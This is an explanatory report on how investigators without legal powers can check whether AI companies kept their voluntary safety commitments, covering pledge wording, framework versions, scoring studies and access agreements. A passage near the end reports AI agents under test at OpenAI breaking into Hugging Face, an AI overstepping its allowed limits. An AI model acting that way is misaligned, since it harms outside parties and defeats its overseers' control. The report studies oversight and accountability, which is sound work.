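# Investigating whether AI companies kept their voluntary safety commitments, without compulsory powers

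## The promises, and the bodies that check them without legal force

A voluntary commitment is a public promise about safety that an AI company makes without a legal duty to do so. Since 2023, the largest AI developers have promised to test their models before release, protect them against theft, publish what the tests found and, in some cases, stop work on a model whose dangers they could not contain. Most of the evidence about whether a company kept its promises is inside the company, in test logs, internal messages, minutes of release meetings and the memories of staff. Courts and some government agencies can force a company to hand that evidence over, but most people who investigate these promises have to rely on what the company published, what it agrees to show them and what other people are willing to tell them.

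### Four kinds of promise

On 21 July 2023 the White House announced commitments from seven US companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Some of the promises called for outside oversight, but Fortune (2023) noted that day that they gave no detail on who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account. Eight more companies joined on 12 September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). Apple became the sixteenth in July 2024 (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment*, 2024).

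The full text, which OpenAI reproduced on its own site, has eight commitments, and breaches of some would be much easier to detect than breaches of others. One is to "publish reports for all new significant model public releases within scope", which an outsider can check by looking for the reports. Another is to commit "generally" to empowering trust and safety teams, which hardly any conduct would clearly breach. The promise of red-teaming falls between these. It means having people attack a system on purpose to find its faults, with attention to biological and chemical weapons, hacking and models that copy themselves. Wherever the text mentions particular models, it covers only those more powerful overall than "the current industry frontier", such as GPT-4, Claude 2 and other systems of mid-2023. The official summary for the eight later signatories has no such limit. It commits the companies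 to "internal and external security testing of their AI systems before their release", so a reader who knows only the summary will think they promised more than the full text contains.

The governments of the United Kingdom and South Korea announced a second set, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, at the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024. This set also included organisations from outside the United States. The copy in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), lists sixteen organisations. Nine are American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, Inflection AI and xAI. The others are Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, Zhipu.ai from China, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates. The British government's page, *Frontier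 AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), records that more had joined by 7 February 2025.

These organisations mainly promised that each would publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the next summit in France. The framework had to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable and describe what the company would do if a model reached one. In the extreme case, the signatories "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". The companies' approaches "may evolve", provided that they explain the changes and their reasons in public updates. So a company did not break the Seoul promise merely by loosening its framework if it publicly explained why, but it probably did if it made the change silently.

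The third kind of promise is the safety framework, a company's own published policy on how it will assess and limit severe risks from its most capable models. Some frameworks are older than the Seoul text. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, days before the summit. A typical framework names a dangerous capability, such as giving real help to someone making a biological weapon, the tests that would show that a model has it, and the safeguards that the company will then put in place. Frameworks are far more specific than the joint declarations and give an investigator much more to check, but a company can rewrite its own framework whenever it likes.

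The newest promise is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six executives signed on 29 September 2026. Infosecurity Magazine named the executives as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The Accord describes four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, in training and in use. They cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and models that break into other systems.
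2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that staff fix the problems they find.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives the reports from all of these and sees that the company deals with what they contain.

The Accord's wording is inconsistent about how firm a promise it makes. Eastland's *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* reported that the document has no legal weight and uses "should" for the four layers. The Western Journal is a partisan outlet, but its *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) is useful for the wording, and its extracts include the line "each of our companies are committed to doing this". Anyone trying to hold a signatory to the Accord would start from that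 line, though a company that wanted to avoid the commitment would point to the "should".

Trump called the Accord "morally binding". Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no enforcement mechanism in the announcement. According to the National Law Review, the Accord also has no penalties and no supervising agency. It sets no qualifications for auditors, no test of their independence and no method for their work, and it does not require companies to publish audits. The lack of a publication requirement is probably the most serious gap for outsiders, since the public record might look much the same whether a company carried out all four layers faithfully or none of them.

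Some dates came later. On 3 December 2026 members of the administration's AI task force met the signatories (SpaceX attended where xAI had signed), and the White House put out a statement that Reuters summarised and The Standard carried. The companies agreed that by 31 December 2026 they would form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce a process for putting the internal controls in place. They committed to having minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. They also "will aim to" have the board committee meet and review compliance with the Accord by that date, which is weaker language than the rest, so a company whose committee did not meet until March could deny that it had broken a promise. TNOnline's *EUA*, a Brazilian report on the same statement, adds that the signatories will coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. It also says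 they stressed the need to develop standards for auditing internal controls, though they had promised to hire the auditors within the month.

### What compulsory power is, and who lacks it

Compulsory power is the legal authority to demand documents, answers, testimony or entry to premises, backed by a court or a penalty.

The first power is a preservation order, which forbids a company to destroy records. It matters most at the start, before anyone knows which records are important. Anyone can ask a company to keep its files, but without legal authority or a lawsuit this is only a request. The second power is the subpoena, a legally enforceable order to produce documents or testify. It can cover every document in a category, including ones the investigator only suspects exist. A person ordered to testify has to answer questions, usually under oath, and lying is an offence. A power of entry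 lets inspectors go to the premises and examine the systems directly.

An investigator without compulsory power can ask for all four, and companies sometimes agree, but the company then chooses what to show. Someone who is voluntarily given ten documents cannot tell whether there is an eleventh that would change their meaning, and the staff who talk may be the ones the company was happy to put forward. Legal compulsion does not completely solve this, because companies can also hide things from a court, but it makes hiding them dangerous.

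Academics, campaign groups, journalists and the non-profit evaluators that test AI models for dangerous abilities have no such power over a private company. Two of these evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, investigated a serious incident at OpenAI in 2026 with the company's agreement. An auditor hired by the company is in a stronger position day to day, since its contract may give it wide access, but the company agreed to that contract and can usually decline to renew it. The external auditors under the Accord belong in this group, and the Accord leaves open the scope of their audits and the safeguards for their independence. The National Law Review made the fair point that an auditor chosen and paid by the company can still do a meaningful review, and that its credibility will depend on that scope and those safeguards.

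Government testing institutes also lack legal force. The UK AI Security Institute, which began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, tests models that companies agree to give it, and no statute lets it demand one. At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, four major developers agreed to open their systems to testing before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) relayed a Politico report that three of the four had yet to give the institute the agreed access by late April 2024. When a developer held back, the institute could only keep asking. The Politico report is one outlet's account from when the institute was a few months old, so it is thin evidence about later years.

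Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the Commerce Department and also works by agreement. RTTNews' *U.S. Government Steps Up AI Oversight With New Testing Agreements* (2026) describes new agreements in May 2026 with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which added to earlier ones with OpenAI and other developers. Under these agreements, CAISI tests models before they go on the market. This is more access than any academic gets, but it covers only the models, not company records such as the minutes of the meeting where managers decided to release an earlier model.

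The White House task force is harder to classify. Its leaders sounded like regulators in October 2026, when they warned AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). But the warning was not a legal demand, and the task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first formal meeting, according to the White House. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, run its working group on the Accord. Several task force members hold other government offices, some of which have their own powers, but the Accord gives the task force none.

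Individual legislators also lack compulsory powers. A member of the US Congress can write to a company, set a deadline, and publish the reply or report that none came. Companies often answer such letters because they fear what comes next, but only the chambers and their committees can issue subpoenas. The British Parliament works in a similar way. Bodies that do have compulsory powers include the Federal Trade Commission, which is the US consumer-protection agency, and the European Commission.

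### Two distinctions

Under paragraph VIII of the Seoul text, companies are to explain how outsiders take part in assessing both "the adequacy of their safety framework" and "their adherence to that framework". An adequacy review is an outside check of whether the policy is good enough to limit the risk, and a compliance review is an outside check of whether the company followed it.

Suppose a company promises in its framework to test every new model before release for how much it could help someone grow a dangerous virus. In a compliance review, investigators check whether staff ran the test on a given model and finished it before the release date. In an adequacy review, they check whether the test was hard enough to reveal anything. A company may fully keep a worthless promise, or break a good one and happen to cause no harm. An adequacy review needs biologists and involves judgments on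 which experts disagree, while a compliance review mainly needs dated records and the exact wording in force at the time. Compliance is therefore the better target for an investigator with few powers, since readers who disagree about how serious the risk of engineered viruses is can still agree that the test took place a week late.

The Accord's third layer comes closer to checking compliance. Its auditor assesses whether controls "are operating as intended" by the company, so weak controls that work as designed would pass. The minimum standards due on 31 January 2027 could provide a firmer test, but under the December statement the companies will set them.

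The other distinction is between present practice and past conduct. An evaluator with access to a model can test it today and repeat the test if anyone doubts the result, but this doesn't establish what staff did in the three weeks before a launch two years ago. The Accord does little to help, because its auditors start work around the end of 2026 and none of the four layers directs them to check whether their client kept its promises of 2023 or 2024.

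Checking past conduct is harder partly because the promises change. Companies replace their frameworks, so the version on a company's website may not be the one that applied at the time. The White House fact sheets of 2023 and 2024 are now on an archive site, under a notice that some links may not work. The signatory can also change, as it did with xAI. Companies delete internal chat messages and logs on routine schedules. The engineers who ran the tests take other jobs, sometimes under contracts that limit what they may say, and after a few years those who stayed may remember a decision but not its date. Once a company withdraws a model from service, outsiders who doubt the published results can no longer test it.

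## Fixing what was promised and reading the public record

Companies rewrite their promises, so an investigator first has to establish which wording applied on the day of the conduct in question. The investigator should then write down what would count as keeping the promise before searching the public record. That record can completely settle whether a company kept some promises, but it contains almost no evidence about others.

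### Which text was in force

Anthropic makes the first step fairly easy. Its policy page (Anthropic, 2026) lists the versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy and the dates they took effect: 1.0 on 19 September 2023, 2.0 on 15 October 2024, 2.1 on 31 March 2025, 2.2 on 14 May 2025, 3.0 on 24 February 2026, and several revisions since. For some versions the company also links a redline, a copy that marks the changes from the previous version. It lists none for version 3.0, which it calls a comprehensive rewrite, so anyone who wants to know what changed has to read 2.2 and 3.0 side by side.

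Even a good list goes out of date. A copy of that page from 26 May 2026 ends at version 3.3, but the changelog in a later copy of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) adds version 3.4, dated 8 July. An investigator who saved the page in June and used it to judge the company's conduct in August would apply an outdated version.

Where a company keeps no list, dated copies in a public web archive such as the Wayback Machine can narrow down when the wording changed. If a copy from 3 March has the old wording and a copy from 20 March has the new one, the company made the change between those dates. It is then unclear which wording applied to conduct on 10 March, unless another record, such as an announcement, settles the date.

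Small edits can matter as much as rewrites. Anthropic described version 2.2 of its policy as a minor revision. It changed one footnote, about which attackers the company's stricter security standard, ASL-3, did not have to stop. Until then the footnote had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". From 14 May 2025 it excluded all sophisticated insiders, as well as any insider working for a state. If a model was not protected against a skilled rogue employee, someone checking whether Anthropic had followed its policy could reach opposite answers for 13 May and 15 May.

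The largest change came with version 3.0 in February 2026, when Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, the original policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of capability. Firstpost, an Indian news site, reported a statement Anthropic gave to Business Insider, confirming that it would "no longer abide by its commitment" to pause and blaming heightened competition and a lack of effective regulation. In version 3.1, that April, Anthropic added that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate, but it did not commit to doing so.

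The withdrawal has no effect on conduct before 24 February 2026. For example, Anthropic published a risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 on 10 February, two weeks before the rewrite. Version 2.2 of the policy, then in force, required extra work once a model crossed a threshold for automating AI research. The company decided that Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, though it admitted that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult". Anyone investigating that decision should ask for the test results and the discussion behind it, and judge them by version 2.2. They should not excuse the company because the later text is looser, or condemn it for missing the Risk Reports that Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) introduced with version 3.0.

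It is harder to say whether the withdrawal itself broke a promise. The newsletter writer thezvi reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely thought it did. A commenter on the LessWrong forum discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* argued that the old policy read as unconditional. Anthropic staff had told the commenter that they would revise the policy as they learned more, but never that it depended on other companies adopting similar policies.

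In the company's favour, GovAI lists regular updates among Anthropic's commitments under the first policy, and Anthropic (2026) announced the change openly and published its reasons, as signatories to the Seoul text agreed to do. The disagreement is over whether a promise to stop in a future emergency is worth anything if the company can cancel it before the emergency arrives. The public record can't settle that, but an investigator can use it to date the withdrawal and then look for any model that met the conditions for a pause while the pledge still applied. Finding one would be much stronger evidence of a breach than the rewriting of the policy is.

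Joint declarations can also have more than one version. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that the White House revised its July 2023 commitments when eight more companies joined that September. The scope changed from models beyond the industry frontier to models more powerful than the best the signing company itself had made. If Cohere, which signed in September, released a model that beat its own earlier ones but was weaker than GPT-4, only the September wording would cover it.

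### From a promise to a test

Once an investigator has the right text, they can write down the duty, the models covered, the trigger, the deadline, the evidence that would show compliance and the evidence that would show a breach. It is best to specify both kinds of evidence before searching, because it is easy to decide afterwards that whatever turned up was enough.

Anthropic's review of its first year under the policy is a simple case. The company had to test its models for dangerous capabilities within three months of the previous round, so dated records of when two successive rounds ended would show whether it had complied. In October 2024 it reported that it had finished its latest evaluations three days late. It explained that the delay had let its teams get better at elicitation, which means drawing out everything a model can do.

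The policy that took effect that same month extended the interval to six months. Under the new policy, the late evaluations would have been almost three months early, and an investigator who used the version on the website in November 2024 would have found no lapse. Anthropic also called the old definition of the interval ambiguous, so an investigator would first have to decide which event started the interval.

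Anthropic also admitted to shortfalls that checking dates could not have revealed. Some evaluations lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as asking the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. In one area, staff had not designed the tests to establish the safety margin the policy required. Anthropic judged that all these lapses posed minimal risk. The review is unusually frank, but the company chose what to include, so the list is best treated as a minimum. A reviewer inside the company could go further and translate each duty into internal controls, with a named person responsible and a record to inspect.

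### The 20% compute pledge

OpenAI's promise of computing power for safety research shows why exact wording matters. On 5 July 2023 the company announced Superalignment, a team that was to find ways of controlling AI systems much more intelligent than people. The team would need a great deal of compute, the processing power of the specialised chips that run AI experiments. In the summary at the top of *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI wrote that it was "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort".

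Further down the page, OpenAI instead promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem of superintelligence alignment, which means getting superintelligent systems to follow human intent. It called the new team its "chief basic research bet" but added that it expected many teams to contribute. This wording commits the compute to a research problem and leaves open who would work on it, whereas most readers of the summary would conclude that the team would get the compute.

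As a test, the fuller wording comes out like this:

| Part of the test | OpenAI's pledge of July 2023 |
|---|---|
| Duty | Devote 20% of the compute secured by 5 July 2023 to superintelligence alignment |
| Models covered | None in particular, since the pledge concerns research |
| Trigger | None: the pledge applied from the day of the announcement |
| Deadline | July 2027, with no targets on the way |
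| Evidence of compliance | The amount secured by July 2023, and allocation records for alignment projects that add up to a fifth of it |
| Evidence of breach | The same records falling short in July 2027, or an earlier decision that made the full amount impossible |

If OpenAI had secured 100 units of compute by July 2023, its promise would have committed 20 units to alignment research over 48 months. At an even pace, the research would have received 20 × 10/48, or about 4.2 units, after ten months. But the company had not promised an even pace, so it could have provided nothing for three years and all 20 units in the fourth without breaking the literal promise.

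The team lasted roughly ten months. On 21 May 2024, days after both of its leaders had announced their departures and OpenAI had disbanded it, Fortune published *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), which reported that the company had never honoured the pledge. Kahn had spoken to six people familiar with the team's work, who all said that it never received anything close to 20% of the compute secured by July 2023. Its allocation came from a company-wide budget that OpenAI reset every quarter, and managers routinely turned down the team's requests for extra capacity between budgets. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's questions.

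One of Kahn's sources also said that nobody had ever told the team how to calculate the 20%. It might have meant 20% each year, 5% each year, or 1% or 2% a year at first with most of it at the end. These readings give very different amounts for the tenth month. (In the 20% row, the 100 units are a yearly supply.)

| Reading | Total owed by July 2027 | Due after ten months at a steady rate within each year |
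|---|---|---|
| 20% every year | 80 units | 16.7 units |
| 5% every year | 20 units | 4.2 units |
| 1% a year for three years, then the rest | 20 units | 0.8 units |
| Everything in the fourth year | 20 units | 0 units |

A team that had received four units would have been nowhere near 20, as the sources said, but almost exactly on schedule if the compute was to be spread evenly over the four years. So their account could be true in every detail without OpenAI having broken the four-year pledge by May 2024. It would show a breach only if the pledge meant 20% a year, or if the compute belonged to the Superalignment team itself, since disbanding the team would then have ended any chance of delivering the rest.

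Jan Leike, who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever, supported part of this account under his own name. The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models* later described him as claiming that the company did not keep the commitment. The posts that Kahn quotes are more limited. Leike wrote that his team was sometimes "struggling for compute" and that its research was getting harder, but he mentioned no percentage. Checking the original words is worthwhile in cases like this, because a complaint about shortages can turn into an accusation of breach within a few weeks of retelling.

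In a letter from the Office of Senator Brian Schatz, five US senators asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, what steps the company was taking to dedicate 20% of "its computing resources" to safety research, or else what percentage it was dedicating. That summer Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, replied that OpenAI would continue to uphold the promise over multiple years, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says dedicated to safety in letter to US lawmakers* (2024). OpenAI also maintained that it had always meant the compute for safety efforts across the company, not for one team. On 1 August Altman posted that OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts "across the entire company", as quoted in Dataconomy (2024).

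The answer is partly right, because the announcement did say that many teams would contribute. But it also said the compute was for superintelligence alignment. "Safety efforts" is a much broader category that could include testing a chatbot for offensive answers, and counting such work would make the 20% far easier to reach.

Altman's version also left out "secured to date", which made the promise sound larger than it was. If OpenAI's total compute had grown from 100 units to 500, the original pledge would still require only 20 units, or 4% of the new total, while 20% of the new total would be 100 units. The senators had dropped the same words from their question, which made it easier for the company to answer without giving a figure. A better question would have been how much compute OpenAI had secured by 5 July 2023, and how much of that had gone to superintelligence alignment by the date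 of the letter.

OpenAI probably gave the team much less than a reader of the announcement would have expected. This is hard to doubt, since six sources gave consistent accounts, one former leader spoke on the record, and the company offered no numbers. The evidence does not establish that OpenAI broke the pledge as written. The quarterly budgets and the refused requests would do much to settle the matter, and an investigator would know whom to ask for them, because Kahn's sources named the executive who passed on the refusals. Whether a misleading summary is unlawful is a separate question for deception law.

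In 2026, Xataka's *Qué significa que las empresas de IA estén teniendo problemas de alineación* reported that OpenAI's new system for monitoring its models can add about 20% to the compute of the work it monitors. This is the same percentage as in the 2023 pledge, but it is a share of the monitored work's compute, not of the company's chips, and the article was not reporting on the pledge. Under Altman's broad wording, OpenAI could perhaps still count the monitoring towards the pledged total.

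### Scoring sixteen companies from public documents

Wang and colleagues tried to test all of the White House commitments at once. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text, and applied them to all sixteen signatories, which gave 480 scores. A company got one point on an indicator if its own public documents, up to 31 December 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described, and zero otherwise. Two members of the group separately scored every company on every indicator, with a source and a quotation for each score. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores (75.6%), and the whole group discussed the rest.

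The average score was 53%, according to the full paper by Wang and colleagues (53.3% in its results section). The abstract on the proceedings page gives 52%, and the sixteen company scores listed in the paper average 52.5%, but the discrepancy is too small to matter. OpenAI scored highest, with 83.3% (25 of the 30 points), followed by Anthropic with 80%. Apple scored lowest, with 13.3%, though it had signed only in July 2024 and so had less time than the others.

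Companies scored lowest on average for protecting model weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would need to copy to run it. The abstract gives the average as 17%, with 11 of the 16 companies at zero. The results section gives 22.9%, but 17% fits the company scores. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each got two of the three points for this commitment, and if Google and Amazon, the only others to score, got one each, the total is 8 out of a possible 48, or about 17%.

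Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a zero means only that they found no sufficient public document. It doesn't prove that the eleven companies left their models unprotected. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, so a company could have kept the others without leaving a public trace. Wang and colleagues defend the method by pointing out that these were high-profile public promises from companies that claim to favour transparency. They also think it fairer to use only what companies choose to disclose, since each company then controls its own score. Because at least one company earned each of the security points, they argue that the others could probably disclose more without helping thieves.

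This is a good argument for publishing more, but a weaker one for treating silence as failure. How strongly silence suggests failure depends on how likely a company would be to publicise keeping its promise. To illustrate with invented percentages, suppose an investigator starts out thinking it equally likely that a company kept its promise or did nothing, and that a company that did nothing has nothing to publish. If companies that keep the promise publicise it 95% of the time, silence raises the chance that this one did nothing from 50% to about 95%, because 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.05) ≈ 0.95. If they publicise it only 20% of the time, silence raises the chance to just 56%.

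Bounties for finding faults are close to the 95% case, because a company that pays outsiders to report weaknesses in its AI systems has to tell them about the scheme. Eight of the sixteen companies scored zero on this commitment, and most of those zeros probably mean that there was no adequate scheme. Programmes for catching disloyal employees are closer to the 20% case, because a company has good reason to keep the details from its staff. Only Anthropic scored the point for this, but it is hard to believe that Google and Microsoft, with their long experience of guarding valuable code, had no such programme.

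High scores need the same caution. The commitment on labelling AI-made audio and images had the highest average, 92.2%, but half of the companies made no audio or image models and got full marks for a promise that did not apply to them. The other eight averaged 83.9%. The authors also gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other conduct conflicted with them. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse.

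Vague wording caused the most trouble. To score the promise of "empowering trust and safety teams", Wang and colleagues had to invent a standard, which required a company to identify such a team and show that it had adequate resources or the authority to act. Only Google and Inflection passed. The standard is sensible, but the companies never agreed to it. Another researcher could reasonably have chosen a different one, and with a promise this loose, that choice heavily affects the score. Wang and colleagues published their reasons and sources for every score, so a reader who disagrees can change the standard and rescore the companies.

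They also excluded press reports and leaks, so Kahn's account of the missing compute could not have affected OpenAI's score. Excluding them makes the comparison between companies more even, but it leaves out most of the evidence that a company would rather not publish.

### Asking the companies in writing

Investigators can also fill gaps in the public record by asking the companies. Wang and colleagues mention that MIT Technology Review put questions to the seven original signatories for the first anniversary of the commitments, and six replied. The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, made a larger attempt on 18 December 2024, when it wrote to companies that had signed the White House commitments, a separate accord on AI and elections, or both. It asked each company for a written statement by 16 January 2025 of the "specific actions" it had taken,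 preferably addressing each numbered commitment in turn, with links to public evidence.

ElevenLabs, which makes artificial voices and had signed only the election accord, replied the same day, pointing to an update it had already published. Google answered on 17 January. Amazon missed the deadline, citing staff absences. Schrantz (2025) sent the company's statement on 28 January, and it did not go through the commitments in order. She wrote that Amazon had done "extensive in-house testing across a range of threat domains" for its Nova models and had worked with other companies on methods for testing chemical and biological risks. On security, she described the encryption of customers' data and a certificate for the company's cloud service, but she did not mention protecting model weights, the subject of the third commitment.

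Google did go through the commitments one at a time, which makes its answers more useful, but some of them match the promises poorly. For the commitment to share information about dangerous capabilities, it listed its contribution to a public programme that gives researchers computing resources. For the commitment on model weights and insider threats, it described its general security framework, its central security teams and a new industry coalition. These may all be worthwhile, but none shows whether the company had a programme to stop an employee from copying an unreleased model.

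The Brennan Center had asked an open question, and open questions let companies choose their best material. An investigator who has already written a test for whether a commitment was kept can ask narrower questions. For Nova, the investigator might ask on what dates the biological tests began and ended, who ran them, and whether the people who approved the release received the results before approving it. The company can still decline to answer, but a direct refusal is easier to report than a general answer about partnerships, and a specific answer can be checked later against a document or a witness.

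### Promises that outsiders can check alone

Investigators can check a promise to publish without the company's cooperation, because the publication itself is the evidence. In the White House commitments, Google promised a public report on each significant new release. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro as an experimental model on 25 March 2025 and published its model card, a document describing a model's abilities, limits and safety tests, about three weeks later. Investigators can establish that delay from the launch announcement and the first dated copy of the card.

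The gap was a breach only if the experimental release counted as a public release and the report was due before Google published it. The release probably counted, since ordinary users could try the model, but the phrase "publish reports for" gives no deadline. The wording therefore supports, at most, a finding that the public had the model for about three weeks without the safety report. This was a poor way to keep a promise meant to inform people about the models they were using, but it was not clearly a violation. If Google had promised to publish "on or before the day of release", the same two dates would have proved a breach.

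Public indexes repeat checks like this across many companies. Wang and colleagues modelled their method on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers each year on 100 indicators of what they disclose. A repeated index has an advantage over a single study because each edition is a dated record of what was public at the time, which helps if a company later removes a page. Scores are less useful for tracking trends if the indicators change between editions, because a company's score can then rise or fall without any change in its behaviour.

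Commentators can sometimes check a pledge faster than an index can. On 12 September 2026 Altman pledged that OpenAI would match Anthropic's promise to take in independent evaluators and give them the same access as employees. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Within weeks, thezvi compared the terms with the pledge in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI had offered the evaluators "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each evaluation needed, and thezvi concluded that this was less access than employees have. He still welcomed the agreements and thought it plausible that they satisfied the separate commitments in the White House Accord.

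He could make this comparison from the text of the pledge and the agreements, without any information from inside the company. It has the same weakness as the early verdicts on the compute pledge. OpenAI described the November agreements as a first phase, so it could still widen the access later and claim to have kept Altman's promise.

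## Access by agreement with the company

An outsider without compulsory powers has to negotiate an access agreement with the company to see internal records such as OpenAI's compute allocations. Even if the company never refuses a request, it can use the terms of that agreement to keep the outsider from seeing evidence of a broken promise.

### What the terms settle

The agreement first sets out the questions to be investigated. Asking "Did staff finish the biological tests on this model before its release?" can lead to a finding that the company kept or broke a promise, whereas asking "How does the company test for biological risks?" leads to a description of current practice, however generous the access. The period covered by the records matters just as much. If a company released the model in March and opens its records from April onwards, the investigator may learn a lot about the company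 but never see the record showing whether the tests were finished before release.

What an investigator finds can depend on who chooses the documents. Suppose a company had to run 200 safety tests over two years and ran ten of them late. An investigator who picks 30 of the 200 records at random has about an 81% chance of finding at least one late test. If the company picks the 30, it can leave out all ten late tests, and nothing in the documents will look wrong. Interviews have the same problem unless the investigator can choose names from a staff list and talk to those people without a manager in the room.

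Payment from the company affects how freely an investigator writes, especially one who hopes for more work. The company will usually want to remove trade secrets and security details from the report, so the agreement has to cover who decides what counts as a secret and whether readers will know that something was removed. It also has to cover whether the company can delay or stop publication.

Either side may want to leave early, and the investigator needs to be free to say publicly that the work stopped and why. Otherwise the company can end the investigation when the findings start to look bad, and outsiders may never know it took place.

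### Six design questions

In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) worked out how a company could invite an outsider to check whether it follows its own framework. They divided the design of such a review into six questions and suggested three levels of ambition for each. The table gives the lowest and highest.

| Question | Minimalist answer | Comprehensive answer |
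|---|---|---|
| Who conducts the review? | One of the Big Four accounting firms | A Big Four firm together with specialists in the relevant fields |
| What information can they use? | Structural sources, such as organisation charts and board minutes | Structural, procedural, operational and technical sources |
| How do they assess compliance? | Against the framework's own wording | Against a detailed list of controls that put the framework into practice |
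| What does the company disclose? | That a review took place | A public summary, with detailed results going privately to key stakeholders |
| What happens if the company is not complying? | It delays nothing | It delays certain actions until it complies in key areas |
| When does the review happen? | Whenever the company decides | Every 12 months |

Outsiders would learn almost nothing from the minimalist version. The reviewers would mostly see how the company intends to govern itself, and the company could keep the result private, so a company that failed could still truthfully announce that it had been reviewed. The middle version adds procedural sources and staff interviews, and the company publishes the overall result. Homewood and colleagues acknowledge that structural sources give only limited assurance, but they think leading companies could manage either of these versions as a first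 attempt, and that companies could become more ambitious with practice.

The middle version may be nearly enough to check an old promise. Homewood and colleagues rate the confidentiality of each source, and most records that date a decision fall below the top rating. Approval emails and request tickets are rated medium and internal reports of events low, while evaluation results, system logs and details of a model's architecture are rated high. To check whether staff ran a test before a launch, an investigator mainly needs the email that approved the release and a dated report that the test had finished, and can often do without the results. A company that refuses such a request on security grounds has a much weaker case than one that refuses to show its model weights.

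Companies have reason to worry about security. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that counted 247 third-party security incidents at public firms between 2000 and 2020. They suggest precautions from other industries, such as a supervised reading room and a log of every file a reviewer opens. These make a review slower and more expensive, but the investigator can still see the evidence.

The detailed list of controls works poorly for checking past conduct, although it looks like the most rigorous method. A control is a specific item that a reviewer can check, such as a quarterly review of the main threats. The company draws up the list and puts any missing controls in place before the reviewer tests a random sample of them. A list from 2026 therefore can't show whether the company kept a promise in 2024, when some of those controls may not have existed.

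The choice of reviewer also depends on the promise. Homewood and colleagues rate the Big Four accounting firms high for experience of compliance reviews and low for AI expertise, and evaluation firms such as METR the other way round. An accountant can establish that a company missed a deadline, but may not notice that a test was far too easy to count as the one the company had promised. Any firm that hopes to keep a large client also has a reason to be lenient, although it has a reputation to protect.

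Interviews can be poor even when reviewers have good access to staff. Homewood and colleagues warn that employees may censor themselves because they fear retaliation, doubt that speaking up will change anything, or have a financial stake in the company's success. Some worry that talking to a reviewer would breach a confidentiality agreement. An access agreement can reduce these problems if it provides for private interviews and requires the company to tell staff in writing what they are free to discuss, but it can do little about employees' financial stake.

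None of the six questions is about which period the review covers. Homewood and colleagues were designing a regular check on a company that wants one, and even their comprehensive version lets the company exempt sources that it considers especially sensitive or costly. They report that by May 2025 Anthropic and G42 had already committed to commissioning compliance reviews. An investigator can check whether the companies kept this commitment by asking who carried out each review, when it ended, and which months and version of the framework it covered.

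### The investigation at OpenAI

In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. On 28 July, after the break-in, METR published a proposal for how outsiders should investigate such incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises the access METR asked for. METR reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July, and METR's team started work at OpenAI's offices that evening.

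Few access agreements are as well documented as this one. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms, partly because METR had made sure at the outset that it could publish them in outline. Two METR employees and a member of staff from Redwood Research, who was working for METR under contract, had seven questions to answer:

1. Which models took part, and was OpenAI using them internally or only testing them?
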